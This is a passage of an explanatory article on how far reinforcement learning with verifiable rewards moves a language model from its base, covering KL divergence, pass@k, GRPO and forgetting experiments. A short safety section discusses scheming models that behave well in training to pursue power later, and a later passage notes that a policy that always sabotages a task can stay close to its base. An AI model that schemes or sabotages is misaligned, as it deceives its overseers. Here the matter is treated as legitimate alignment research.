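# How far reinforcement learning for reasoning moves a language model from its base

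## What it means for training to move a model a short distance

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and code. It is the main technique behind "reasoning models" such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and it raises scores by wide margins. Many studies have nonetheless found that a model after RLVR is much like the model before it. The studies measure this similarity in different ways. Some compare the probabilities of the models' outputs, some compare their weights, and some compare which problems they can solve given hundreds of tries.

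### From pretraining to verifiable rewards

A language model uses a large set of numbers, its weights, to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. To write a response, the model samples a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of these tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses to any prompt. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution the policy.

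Pretraining sets a model's weights by training it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model has learned a good deal of mathematics, along with the many mistakes people make in it. Developers often follow pretraining with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate a much smaller set of given responses. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, describes this stage as teaching the model formatting and preparing it to follow instructions.

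In RLVR, the model writes its own solutions rather than imitating examples, and a checker scores them. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. For mathematics, the checker extracts the answer from a marked box and compares it with the known answer; for code, it runs a set of tests. It does not score the reasoning itself. Some developers apply RLVR directly to a pretrained model, which they call zero RL, while others start from a model that has already been through SFT. In a comparison, the base model is whichever of these the RLVR run started from.

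### One step of training with GRPO

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most widely used algorithms for RLVR belong to the GRPO (group relative policy optimization) family. GRPO first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which used a learned model for scoring. When a checker does the scoring instead, one step works as follows.

1. The current model writes a group of responses to the same question. The *DeepSeekMath* run used 64.
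2. The checker gives each response its reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
4. An update to the weights makes the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens of the others less so.

Suppose the group has eight responses and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one were right, its advantage would be +2.65, so training reinforces a right response more strongly when right responses are rarer in the group. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a correct line of algebra in a failed solution is penalized along with the rest.

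If all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that discards such groups. RLVR is on-policy, meaning that it trains on responses sampled from the current model, so it can't directly reinforce a correct solution that the model never writes. This is one reason to suspect that RLVR keeps a model close to its base.

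GRPO also clips its updates. It compares each token's new probability with its probability when the response was sampled. Once the ratio has moved past a set margin in the rewarded direction, moving it further doesn't improve the training objective. With a margin of 20%, raising a rewarded token's probability from 0.50 to 0.60 improves the objective, but raising it beyond 0.60 adds nothing. The next batch is sampled from the updated model, and the margin is then measured from that model's probabilities, so clipping restrains each step without limiting how far the model moves over thousands of steps.

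### KL divergence and its units

The usual measure of how far the outputs have moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = average, over x drawn from P, of [log P(x) − log Q(x)].

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. People call it a distance, although it is not a true metric, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training. For one thing, the order of P and Q matters.

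Suppose a base model writes half its solutions in prose and half as code, and the trained model writes 99% in prose. The reverse KL, KL(trained ‖ base), averages over the trained model's responses and is 0.64 nats. The forward KL, KL(base ‖ trained), averages over the base model's responses and is 1.61 nats. If the trained model stopped writing code altogether, the reverse KL would rise only to 0.69, while the forward KL would be infinite. Reverse KL increases sharply when a trained model does things its base would hardly ever do, but much less when it stops doing things its base used to do. A reported KL means little without its direction and the prompts used to measure it, since a model may have changed a great deal on mathematics and hardly at all on cooking.

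Response length matters even more. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the divergence for a whole response is the sum of the per-token terms. At 0.01 nats per token, the trained model's chosen token is on average about 1% more likely than it was under the base model. Over a 5,000-token response, this adds up to 50 nats, making a typical response about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely under the trained model as under its base. Over a 200-token answer, it adds up to 2 nats, or a factor of about seven. A study can therefore make the same run look like a small change by reporting divergence per token, or a large one by reporting it per response, and both descriptions are correct.

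An average also doesn't show which tokens changed. A divergence of 50 nats over a 5,000-token response could come from a change of 0.01 nats on every token, or from a change of one nat on each of 50 tokens and none elsewhere. A larger divergence doesn't necessarily mean better mathematics either, because a new habit of phrasing can add as much to it as a new method. The divergence between the two models' final answers cannot exceed the divergence between their whole responses, and it can be much smaller.

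### The KL penalty

Developers can also put the divergence into the training objective. The model then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference),

where the reference is a fixed copy of some earlier model, usually the one training started from, and the coefficient β sets the price of moving away. Shah and colleagues list the usual reasons for this KL penalty: it keeps the text coherent, discourages the model from exploiting flaws in the reward, and protects abilities the model already had.

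Lambert derives the policy that maximizes this objective. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. With rewards of 0 and 1, all correct responses are multiplied by the same factor, so their probabilities relative to each other don't change. At β = 0.5 the factor is about 7. At 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, it is about 70 billion, so at full optimization that penalty would leave wrong answers with almost no probability on any question the reference model could occasionally get right. Real runs end well short of this optimum, since trained models still fail problems that they sometimes solve.

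A penalty therefore discourages drift from the reference without setting a limit on it. Early work on training from human feedback came closer to setting a limit, with a target KL and a controller that raised β whenever the policy exceeded it. A penalty also keeps a model near its starting point only if the reference stays fixed. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* resets the reference to the current model at the start of each round, so the total drift can keep growing.

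The implementation can also weaken the penalty. Exact KL is infeasible to compute for long texts, so training code estimates it from samples. Shah and colleagues examined two common estimators, each placed either in the reward or in the loss. All four arrangements estimate the divergence without bias, but only one, the plain log-ratio subtracted from the reward, also gives the correct gradient in on-policy training. When the same log-ratio is placed in the loss, its gradient averages zero, so it does not systematically pull the model towards the reference. GRPO's arrangement gives a biased gradient, though it trained stably in their experiments. Two runs with the same β may therefore be restrained to quite different degrees.

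Many recent recipes have no KL penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* leaves it out to encourage exploration, and Lambert reports the same of the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. If a model trained without the penalty still ends near its base, something other than the penalty must explain why.

### pass@k

Researchers measure whether a model can solve a problem, which KL divergence does not show, with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. On three of the problems, its chance of success per sample was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A single attempt at the last of these almost always fails, but 100 attempts have about a 39% chance of at least one success.

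To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues draw n samples for each problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sample draws that contain no correct answer. They then average the result over the problems. With n = 200, k = 100 and one correct sample, the estimate is 0.5, because a random half of the samples contains the correct one half the time. The tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate p = c/n and compute 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives 0.39 here. The shortcut is too low on average, because the curve relating p to the chance of total failure bends, and errors in p don't cancel out.

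Yue and colleagues use pass@k at large k to mark the boundary of what a model can solve. They concede that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would produce a solution, so "solvable" always means solvable within some number of tries. In mathematics, a model can also reach the right number by bad reasoning, and more tries bring more lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues checked samples of the reasoning by hand. The boundary also depends on sampling settings such as temperature, which makes sampling more varied when it is raised. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was much higher at k = 100 than at k = 1.

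### Three distances that can disagree

A claim that RLVR moves a model only a short distance can refer to its output probabilities, its weights or the set of problems it can solve. KL divergence measures movement in outputs, and comparing pass@k before and after training measures movement in solvable problems. For weights, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, use update sparsity, the share of weights whose stored values are the same before and after training. They count two values as the same if they differ by no more than 0.00001. Update sparsity does not measure how far the remaining weights moved.

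None of these distances determines the others. Raising a single bias in the output layer far enough could make a model repeat one token forever without any other weight changing. Conversely, shuffling the units inside a layer, together with their connections, can change nearly every stored value in that layer without changing any output. In a milder example from practice, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the KL penalty, which acts on outputs, had little effect on how many weights changed.

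Training can also change a model's outputs very little and still change which problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves a certain problem once in 100 tries, and training cuts that to once in ten million without changing the relative probabilities of its wrong answers. The reverse KL for the whole response is only about 0.01 nats. Yet pass@256 falls from 92% to roughly 1 in 40,000, so for any practical purpose the model can no longer solve the problem. Conversely, a model that only learns to lay out its solutions differently can have a large KL and still solve exactly the same problems.

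### Why the distance matters for safety

Scheming means behaving well in training or testing in order to gain power or pursue other goals later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, put the chance of it at about 25% for a goal-directed, somewhat better than human model trained by standard methods. A schemer can earn as much reward as an honest model, so training that selects hard for reward may select a schemer. A pretrained model mostly imitates human text, and *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* argues that current reinforcement learning adds too little information to pull models far from that largely benign starting point. Its author's estimate of the chance of scheming in the first AIs able to speed up safety research tenfold fell from about 25% to 15%. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* expects the influence of pretraining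 to shrink as developers optimize behavior harder. Some people therefore propose to limit reinforcement learning, so that it has less power to select a scheming model, but others doubt that this would help. Carlsmith leans towards training that optimizes harder for reward, because it leaves less uncertainty about what sort of model results. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a KL constraint keeping an agent close to a purely predictive base model stops being reliable once the agent is advanced enough. Even if a limit did work, developers might have to give up much of the capability they train for, unless a model can improve greatly at tasks such as mathematics while staying near its base.

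## How little a model must change to succeed far more often

A model can go from failing a problem nearly every time to solving it nearly every time while its output distribution shifts by only a few nats of KL divergence. For a single prompt, an exact formula gives the smallest divergence this improvement requires. That minimum grows only with the logarithm of how rare success was at first.

### The smallest divergence for one prompt

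Take one prompt and sort all possible responses into correct and incorrect ones. Let z be the probability that the base model answers correctly, and a the probability that the trained model does. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, split the reverse KL, KL(trained ‖ base), into four terms:

a ln(a/z) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − z)) + a K₊ + (1 − a) K₋.

Here K₊ is the divergence between the two models' distributions over responses, given that the response is correct, and K₋ is the corresponding divergence for incorrect responses. The total divergence splits this way because the probability of any correct response is the probability of being correct times the probability of that response among the correct ones, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

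The first two terms depend only on the success rates. The other two cannot be negative, and they vanish if training leaves the relative odds within each group unchanged. The minimum is therefore

a ln(a/z) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − z)).

To raise its success rate from z to a with the smallest possible KL divergence from its base, a model multiplies the probability of every correct response by a/z and that of every incorrect response by (1 − a)/(1 − z). At a = 1, this minimum divergence is ln(1/z).

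Suppose a base model solves a problem by algebra 6% of the time and by writing code 4% of the time. It gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and another 30% of the time. The policy closest to the base that succeeds 90% of the time uses algebra 54% of the time and code 36%, and gives the two wrong answers about 6.7% and 3.3% of the time. It diverges from the base by 1.76 nats. A model that reached 90% by code alone would diverge by 2.58 nats, because it would also have dropped a method that worked.

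| Base model's success rate | Minimum KL to reach 90% (nats) | Minimum KL to reach 100% (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.89 | 6.91 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 12.11 | 13.82 |

Once success is rare, making it ten times rarer adds only about 2.1 nats to the KL divergence from the base model that is needed to reach a 90% success rate. Starting from one in a million, reaching 90% takes 12.1 nats, or 0.0024 nats per token over a 5,000-token response. At 0.01 nats per token, the same response would total 50 nats, in principle enough to raise a success rate from 1 in 5 × 10²¹ to 100%.

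Wang and colleagues show that the same reweighting also minimizes the forward KL, KL(base ‖ trained), though the minimum differs from that of the reverse KL. Reaching a 90% success rate requires a forward KL of at least about 2.3 nats, whether the base model succeeds once in a thousand tries or once in a million. Reaching 100% requires an infinite forward KL, because the trained model must give zero probability to wrong answers that the base model sometimes produces.

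### Which tokens have to change

The nearest policy that always succeeds multiplies each token's probability by the base model's chance of success after that token, divided by its chance just before. Suppose a base model succeeds 10% of the time overall. It starts with approach A 80% of the time and then succeeds in 5% of cases, and it starts with approach B 20% of the time and then succeeds in 30%. The nearest perfect policy starts with A 40% of the time and with B 60%. This first choice accounts for 0.38 of the 2.30 nats, and later choices account for the rest. Tokens that don't affect the chance of success keep their old probabilities, so a model could in principle improve a great deal while changing its behavior at only a few points in each solution.

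### Averages over many prompts

Published results usually give a success rate averaged over a set of problems. Because the formula is convex, putting these averages into it gives only a lower bound on the average divergence.

Suppose a base model always solves five of ten problems, never solves four, and solves the last once in a thousand tries. If training makes it solve the last one every time, average accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, and the formula gives 0.02 nats. The true minimum is 6.9 nats on that problem and zero on the others, an average of 0.69, about 34 times as much. Gains and losses on different problems can also cancel out. If a model learned to solve the half of a test it used to fail and forgot how to solve the other half, its accuracy would stay at 50% and the formula would give zero.

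### The optimum under a KL penalty

The nearest policies are also the ones that a KL penalty favors. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, prove that the optimum under such a penalty, the base distribution reweighted by e^(reward/β), is unique. It has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. When the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, the optimum multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β):

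a/(1 − a) = e^(1/β) × z/(1 − z).

The relative odds within each group stay the same, so this is the nearest policy with that success rate. As β falls from a very large value towards zero, the optimal policy moves from the base model to perfect success, and at every point it is the nearest policy with its success rate.

The effect of a given β depends heavily on how often the base model already solves a problem. At β = 0.11, the optimal policy raises a success rate of 1 in 10 to 99.9% and a rate of 1 in 1,000 to 90%, but it raises a rate of one in a million to only 0.9%. Even with perfect optimization, then, a model trained with a fixed penalty still fails almost every time on the hardest problems.

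The match with the nearest policy also depends on a purely pass-or-fail reward. In their own runs, Zhu and colleagues penalized responses that were too long. With this penalty, the optimal policy favors short correct responses over long ones, so some of its divergence from the base model comes from shortening responses.

### Why on-policy training might end near the minimum

Without a KL penalty, all policies that always answer correctly score the same, however far they are from the base model. One of them recites a single memorized solution. If that solution has 200 tokens and the base model gives it a log probability of −1 nat per token, the policy is 200 nats from the base. If the base model succeeds one time in ten, the nearest policy that always answers correctly is only 2.3 nats away.

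Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that under certain conditions, policy-gradient training ends at the nearest perfect policy that the model can represent. Policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, raise the log probability of sampled responses in proportion to their reward or advantage. The proof treats each round of training as two moves:

1. Sample responses from the current policy and discard the incorrect ones. The distribution of what remains is the nearest perfect policy to the current one.
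2. Fit the model to that distribution as closely as the model can represent it.

When the reward is 0 or 1, a policy-gradient step points in the same direction as a step towards the fit in the second move. Repeating the two moves is a form of expectation–maximization, an established statistical algorithm whose convergence theory completes the proof. SFT on solutions from elsewhere has no counterpart to the first move, so it pulls the model towards the distribution those solutions came from, however far away that is.

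The theorem assumes a finite set of responses, a pass/fail reward and at least one perfect policy that the model can represent. It also assumes that the representable policies form an exponential family, a class of distributions with a simple geometry. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the policies a neural network can represent generally don't form one, so real training may miss the minimum. Finally, the theorem assumes that the model gives every response some probability. Such a model can approach perfect success but never reach it, so the theorem is best read as describing a limit.

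The proof also requires the fit in the second move to be exact, or its errors to add up to a finite total. Real training takes one small step towards the fit and then samples again, which can matter even in a very simple model. Suppose a model has a separate score for each response and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The policy gradient raises the score of each correct response in proportion to its current probability. In the earlier example, the score for algebra would rise one and a half times as fast as the score for code, so algebra's lead would widen, whereas the nearest policy keeps the ratio at three to two. The model would still approach perfect success, but with less variety and a larger divergence than necessary. In a language model, all responses share the same weights, so the effect may be weaker or stronger.

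Zhu and colleagues bound the movement in a single step. They treat the step as fitting the model to a target, the exponentially reweighted distribution. If the target is close to the current policy, then

KL(new ‖ current) ≤ (1 + o(1)) × KL(target ‖ current),

where the o(1) term vanishes as the target approaches the current policy. A small step thus moves the policy no further than the distance to its target, give or take a small correction. The proof assumes that the log probabilities vary smoothly with the weights and that the fit is the best the model can achieve.

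Zhu and colleagues also give a bound based on clipping for training without a KL penalty. If clipping kept every token's probability within 20% of its old value, the divergence could not exceed 0.22 nats per token, or about 0.02 when the steps are small. Over 5,000 tokens, even the smaller bound allows 100 nats in one step, far more than any entry in the table. The bound can also fail, because an update made for one token can push another token's probability past the 20% margin.

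Limiting the KL divergence of each step does not limit the divergence over the whole run either. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the weights. A thousand steps of 0.0001 nats each add up to about 0.1 nats if their directions are unrelated, but about 100 nats if they all go in the same direction. Reinforcement learning that keeps rewarding the same behavior could plausibly come closer to the second case.

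On-policy sampling alone is not enough to keep a model near the minimum. Wang and colleagues studied self-distillation, in which a copy of the model acts as a teacher after being given extra information, such as a worked solution. The student generates its own responses, and training moves each of its token distributions towards the teacher's. They prove that the divergence of the teacher's target exceeds the minimum for its success rate, and that the excess is exactly the expected divergence between the target and the nearest policy, summed over the tokens of a response. For instance, a teacher given an algebraic solution may favor algebra even when code works just as well. In their experiments, self-distilled models drifted further than models trained with GRPO, though self-distillation also used a learning rate ten times higher.

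### How much information a reward carries

Another reason to expect small changes is that the reward carries little information. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares how much information a model can get from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit per attempt, the information in a fair coin toss, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1 in 10, the average is 0.47 bits, and at 1 in 1,000 it is 0.011.

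In pretraining, the model can learn from every token it predicts. Identifying one token among 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a well-trained model can infer most of that information from context, which leaves about 3 bits to learn. An attempt at a hard mathematics problem may run to more than 10,000 tokens, so the single reward for the attempt supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents that write a million tokens per task, the reward supplies less than a millionth of a bit per token.

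Oxford AIGI notes that these are upper limits, which a model need not reach. Partial credit could also raise the limit for reinforcement learning, and a bit of information about success may be more useful than a bit about the wording of a hasty online comment. Its best guess is that the shortage of information makes the gains narrow, so models improve a great deal at the tasks in training and much less at anything else.

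*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) tries to explain why reinforcement learning can produce large gains within ten steps, while ten steps of pretraining achieve next to nothing. Its explanation, which it labels speculative, is that the bits from a reward all concern success at the task, whereas most of the bits in pretraining concern details that have little to do with it. On this account, reinforcement learning works when the base model is only a few bits away from the desired behavior. It could not teach a model language from scratch, and developers rely on earlier training to bring the model close enough to learn harder tasks.

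Fine-tuning a model on its own successful solutions works less well than reinforcement learning, even though fine-tuning trains on every token. The essay cites this as evidence, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information is which solutions passed. One round of such fine-tuning on fresh samples is the same as policy-gradient training with a reward of 0 or 1, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that this simple method behaved much like GRPO on science questions. When fine-tuning does worse, the cause may be stale samples or the lack of a penalty for wrong answers.

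The argument from information is consistent with a result by Schulman that Zhu and colleagues discuss: reinforcement learning that trains only a very small add-on to the weights can match training of all the weights. But the argument doesn't establish that a model stays close to its base, because it limits what the model can learn about a task, not how far its outputs can drift. An attempt's outcome may carry one bit of information, but the size of the resulting update depends on the learning rate, and much of the update can be noise from whichever responses the model happened to sample.

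### Bits of selection and what they leave out

Another way to divide the credit between pretraining and reinforcement learning is to count how many times each stage doubles the probability of success. Each doubling is one bit of selection. Suppose random tokens would solve a task with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, roughly the chance of producing one particular 20-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000. If pretraining and other imitation raise this to 1 in 1,000, they supply 322 bits. If reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%, it supplies about 10. These numbers are invented, but almost any realistic starting point gives imitation the larger share.

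The last 10 bits may still matter as much as the rest. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries is useless for most purposes, while one that succeeds nine times in ten may be very useful. The count also leaves out what the bits control. Learning the capital of every country takes at least hundreds of bits, while the choice between answering truthfully and lying takes one. A model's goals and general ways of reasoning might likewise take little information compared with its knowledge, but they matter far more for safety.

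The minimum-KL formula supports this objection because it applies to any category of response, including harmful ones. If a base model would sabotage a certain task once in a million attempts, a policy that always sabotages it can be as close as 13.8 nats to the base model. The minimum is the same for a policy that always solves a problem the base model solves once in a million attempts. A small divergence therefore rules out behavior that the base model would almost never produce, but not behavior that is merely rare.

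### Why real runs may move further

The formula gives the minimum divergence that an improvement requires, but a real training run may produce much more. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently of the others, so its chance of completing the task is 10⁻²⁰. If training raises the rate to 95% per step, the model completes the task 36% of the time. That improvement requires a divergence of only about 16 nats, but this model's divergence is about 40 nats. A policy that reached 36% with the minimum divergence would still make the base model's mistakes in most of its failed attempts, whereas the trained model gets most steps right even when it fails. Some of the extra divergence can therefore reflect skill that the final success rate doesn't measure.

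Other extra movement may be useless, such as new turns of phrase or longer responses. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, learning to solve one problem can also change its responses to others that needed no change. Even in Shenfeld and colleagues' toy image task, supervised training on labels chosen to minimize the divergence preserved more of the old skills than reinforcement learning did, which suggests that reinforcement learning had not reached the minimum divergence. Finding out how far a real run exceeds that minimum requires measuring the trained model.

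## How far outputs drift under reinforcement learning and supervised training

Researchers can measure how far a training run moves a model by training copies of one base model in different ways and comparing their outputs. In the main comparisons, reinforcement learning moves the model much less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does and preserves more of its other abilities.

### The RL's Razor experiments

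Shenfeld and colleagues trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, on one new task each: answering mathematics questions, answering chemistry questions or calling software tools. They trained some copies with GRPO, using a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty, and others with SFT on the same prompts. For mathematics, the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 wrote up to 16 solutions to each question, and SFT used one that reached the right answer.

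Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings, because a single run of each method would be hard to interpret. A higher learning rate can raise accuracy on the new task while worsening performance more on other tasks. They tested each model on the new task and on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming, then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved.

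As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old benchmarks stayed almost flat with GRPO but fell with SFT. The loss was worst in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a sharp drop on the old benchmarks. In chemistry and tool use, models trained with SFT kept some of their old abilities at moderate accuracy on the new task but lost them quickly at higher accuracy. On the chemistry questions, GRPO reached the same accuracy as SFT with a much smaller KL divergence from the base model. SFT on chemistry produced the same trade-off between new and old tasks in larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

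These results are plotted as curves, but *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for a similar comparison. One task is Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. SFT on a larger model's answers raised the Countdown accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 25.5 points but lowered its average score on other tasks by 36.4 points. GRPO raised Countdown accuracy by 60.4 points and the average on other tasks by 0.5. On instruction following, SFT gained more than GRPO (25.2 points against 18.4) but also lost more on other tasks (27.8 points against 3.4).

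Both groups attribute the difference to on-policy data. In the chemistry experiments, a method that learns from both right and wrong answers written by other models caused about as much forgetting as SFT, so learning from wrong answers is not enough to reduce forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that removing GRPO's KL penalty had little effect on forgetting, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following.

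### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

To find out what determines the loss of old abilities, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task on which they could train a network to convergence hundreds of times. They first trained a small network to recognize images of clothing and to label each handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing.

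Shenfeld and colleagues plotted this forgetting against forward KL, KL(base ‖ trained), on the digit images, and the results of SFT and reinforcement learning fell on a single curve. A quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96. The R² was 0.93 for reverse KL, but only 0.34 to 0.58 for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, the quadratic fit on forward KL had an R² of 0.71, which the researchers attribute to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. They call the relationship an empirical forgetting law. It lets researchers predict damage to old abilities using only prompts for the new task.

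If the law is right, SFT should cause little forgetting when its labels require little movement from the base model. To test this, the researchers calculated "oracle" labels, which give each image the always-correct distribution nearest to the base model's. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this distribution the filtered model. The base model was originally trained on labels chosen at random from the five correct digits, so it would have spread its probability fairly evenly over them, and the oracle labels preserve that spread. Labeling every even number 0 instead requires a reverse KL of about ln 5, or 1.6 nats, even if the base model never makes a mistake. SFT on the oracle labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another test, SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off. Both results suggest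 that forgetting depends on the distribution a model learns rather than the algorithm used to train it.

In that case, SFT on a language model's own correct answers should be nearly harmless, because those answers come from the filtered model. Chen and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt from the initial model, discarded the wrong ones, trained on the rest, and found severe forgetting. The model probably learned those particular responses instead of the full distribution, which so few samples represent poorly. When they drew fresh samples at the start of every epoch, SFT caused little or no forgetting, and the resulting model was at least about as accurate as one trained on a larger model's answers.

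### KL values from RLVR runs

Few papers on RLVR publish their KL values as numbers, but Chen and colleagues do for two small models, each trained for two epochs on 10,000 to 13,000 prompts. GRPO had a KL penalty with β = 0.05. The values are estimates of KL(base ‖ trained) on 100 evaluation examples. The paper does not name the estimator or the unit, but the values are almost certainly per response, because a value of 70.6 nats per token would mean that the trained model typically gave the base model's tokens probabilities of around 10⁻³¹.

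The table gives each KL value, followed in brackets by the average loss on other tasks in percentage points.

| Model and new task | GRPO | SFT on the model's own answers | SFT on a larger model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instruction following | 2.6 (1.6) | 52.4 (6.9) | 61.1 (26.2) |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 4.1 (0.3) | 39.3 (34.6) | 48.4 (28.9) |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 70.6 (−0.6) | 796.7 (25.3) | 1,254.7 (24.2) |
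| Qwen 1.5B, instruction following | 1.5 (0.6) | 25.0 (3.0) | 47.8 (6.2) |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 0.4 (0.5) | 3.0 (14.0) | 9.2 (11.9) |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 34.9 (0.9) | 896.1 (19.5) | 846.6 (29.5) |

The KL divergence was 7 to 32 times as large with SFT as with GRPO. But the GRPO values range from 0.4 to 70.6 nats, so no single figure describes how far RLVR moves a model. The distance also depends on the starting point. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of openly documented models, reports that RLVR reached the same training reward from an SFT model as from one with further preference training, but the SFT model moved further from its start.

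These values can be compared with the theoretical minimum even without the base models' success rates. The minimum forward KL for reaching a success rate of a from any lower rate is at most ln(1/(1 − a)), which is 4.6 nats for 99%. The Llama model's 70.6 nats on Countdown would be necessary only if the trained model failed no more than about twice in 10³¹ attempts. Nearly all of that drift must therefore come from changes in something other than the success rate, such as the length, wording or method of the solutions. The 0.4 nats for general knowledge could be much closer to the minimum, because raising the success rate on one question from 60% to 90% takes at least 0.31 nats.

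The table also weakens the case for the forgetting law. Across all the runs, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52. In four of the six rows, the SFT run with the larger KL forgot less. The Qwen model lost 14 points after SFT on general knowledge, with a KL of 3.0, but less than one point after GRPO on Countdown, with a KL of 34.9. Responses to the two tasks may differ in length, but Countdown responses would have to be about 12 times as long for the KL per token to match.

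*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the law on models with 7 and 8 billion weights. On one dataset, a larger KL per token came with more forgetting. On a set of biomedical questions, the correlation was often negative. Each correlation rests on only six runs, so the evidence is weak, but the close fit in the toy task did not carry over to every setting.

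### How common estimators can mislead

A KL value also depends on how researchers estimate it. The plain log-ratio is correct on average, but with few samples the estimate can be negative, which the true divergence never is. GRPO uses an alternative by Schulman, which Shah and colleagues write as r − 1 − ln r, where r is the base model's probability divided by the trained model's. It is also correct on average and is never negative. Another option, half the square of the log-ratio, is biased, and *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) finds this bias harmless only when the two models are close.

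In the earlier example, the base model splits its solutions evenly between prose and code, the trained model writes 99% of its solutions in prose, and the true reverse KL is 0.64 nats.

| Estimator | Value for a prose response | Value for a code response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio, −ln r | 0.68 | −3.91 | 0.64 |
| Schulman's, r − 1 − ln r | 0.19 | 45.09 | 0.64 |
| Squared, ½(ln r)² | 0.23 | 7.65 | 0.31 |

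A sample of 50 responses has a 60% chance of containing no code, in which case Schulman's estimator gives 0.19 nats, less than a third of the true value. If the sample contains one code response, the estimate rises to 1.09 nats. The error comes from responses that the base model favored but the trained model almost never produces. The divergence logged during training can therefore be too low most of the time, with an occasional spike.

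Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, saw a similar effect in a small model trained to write positive film reviews. The plain log-ratio gave 6.76 nats per response, with a standard deviation of 0.16 for estimates from one sample per prompt. Schulman's estimator gave 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54. The instability came from rare negative reviews, which the original model had often written.

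They propose a better estimator, which computes the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position in a sampled response instead of using only the sampled token. It works because the divergence for a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, which *Sparse but Critical* (2026) also proves. The estimator gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.11, and its estimates can never be negative.

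All of these estimators use the trained model's own responses, so they measure reverse KL, whereas the forgetting law uses forward KL. Measuring forward KL requires responses sampled from the base model, which an ordinary training run does not produce.

### Forgetting across a sequence of tasks

All of these comparisons involved training on a single new task. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that take both images and text on five tasks in a row: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets on which the models started out weak. A model may have seen older benchmarks in pretraining, which could make those skills easier to retain.

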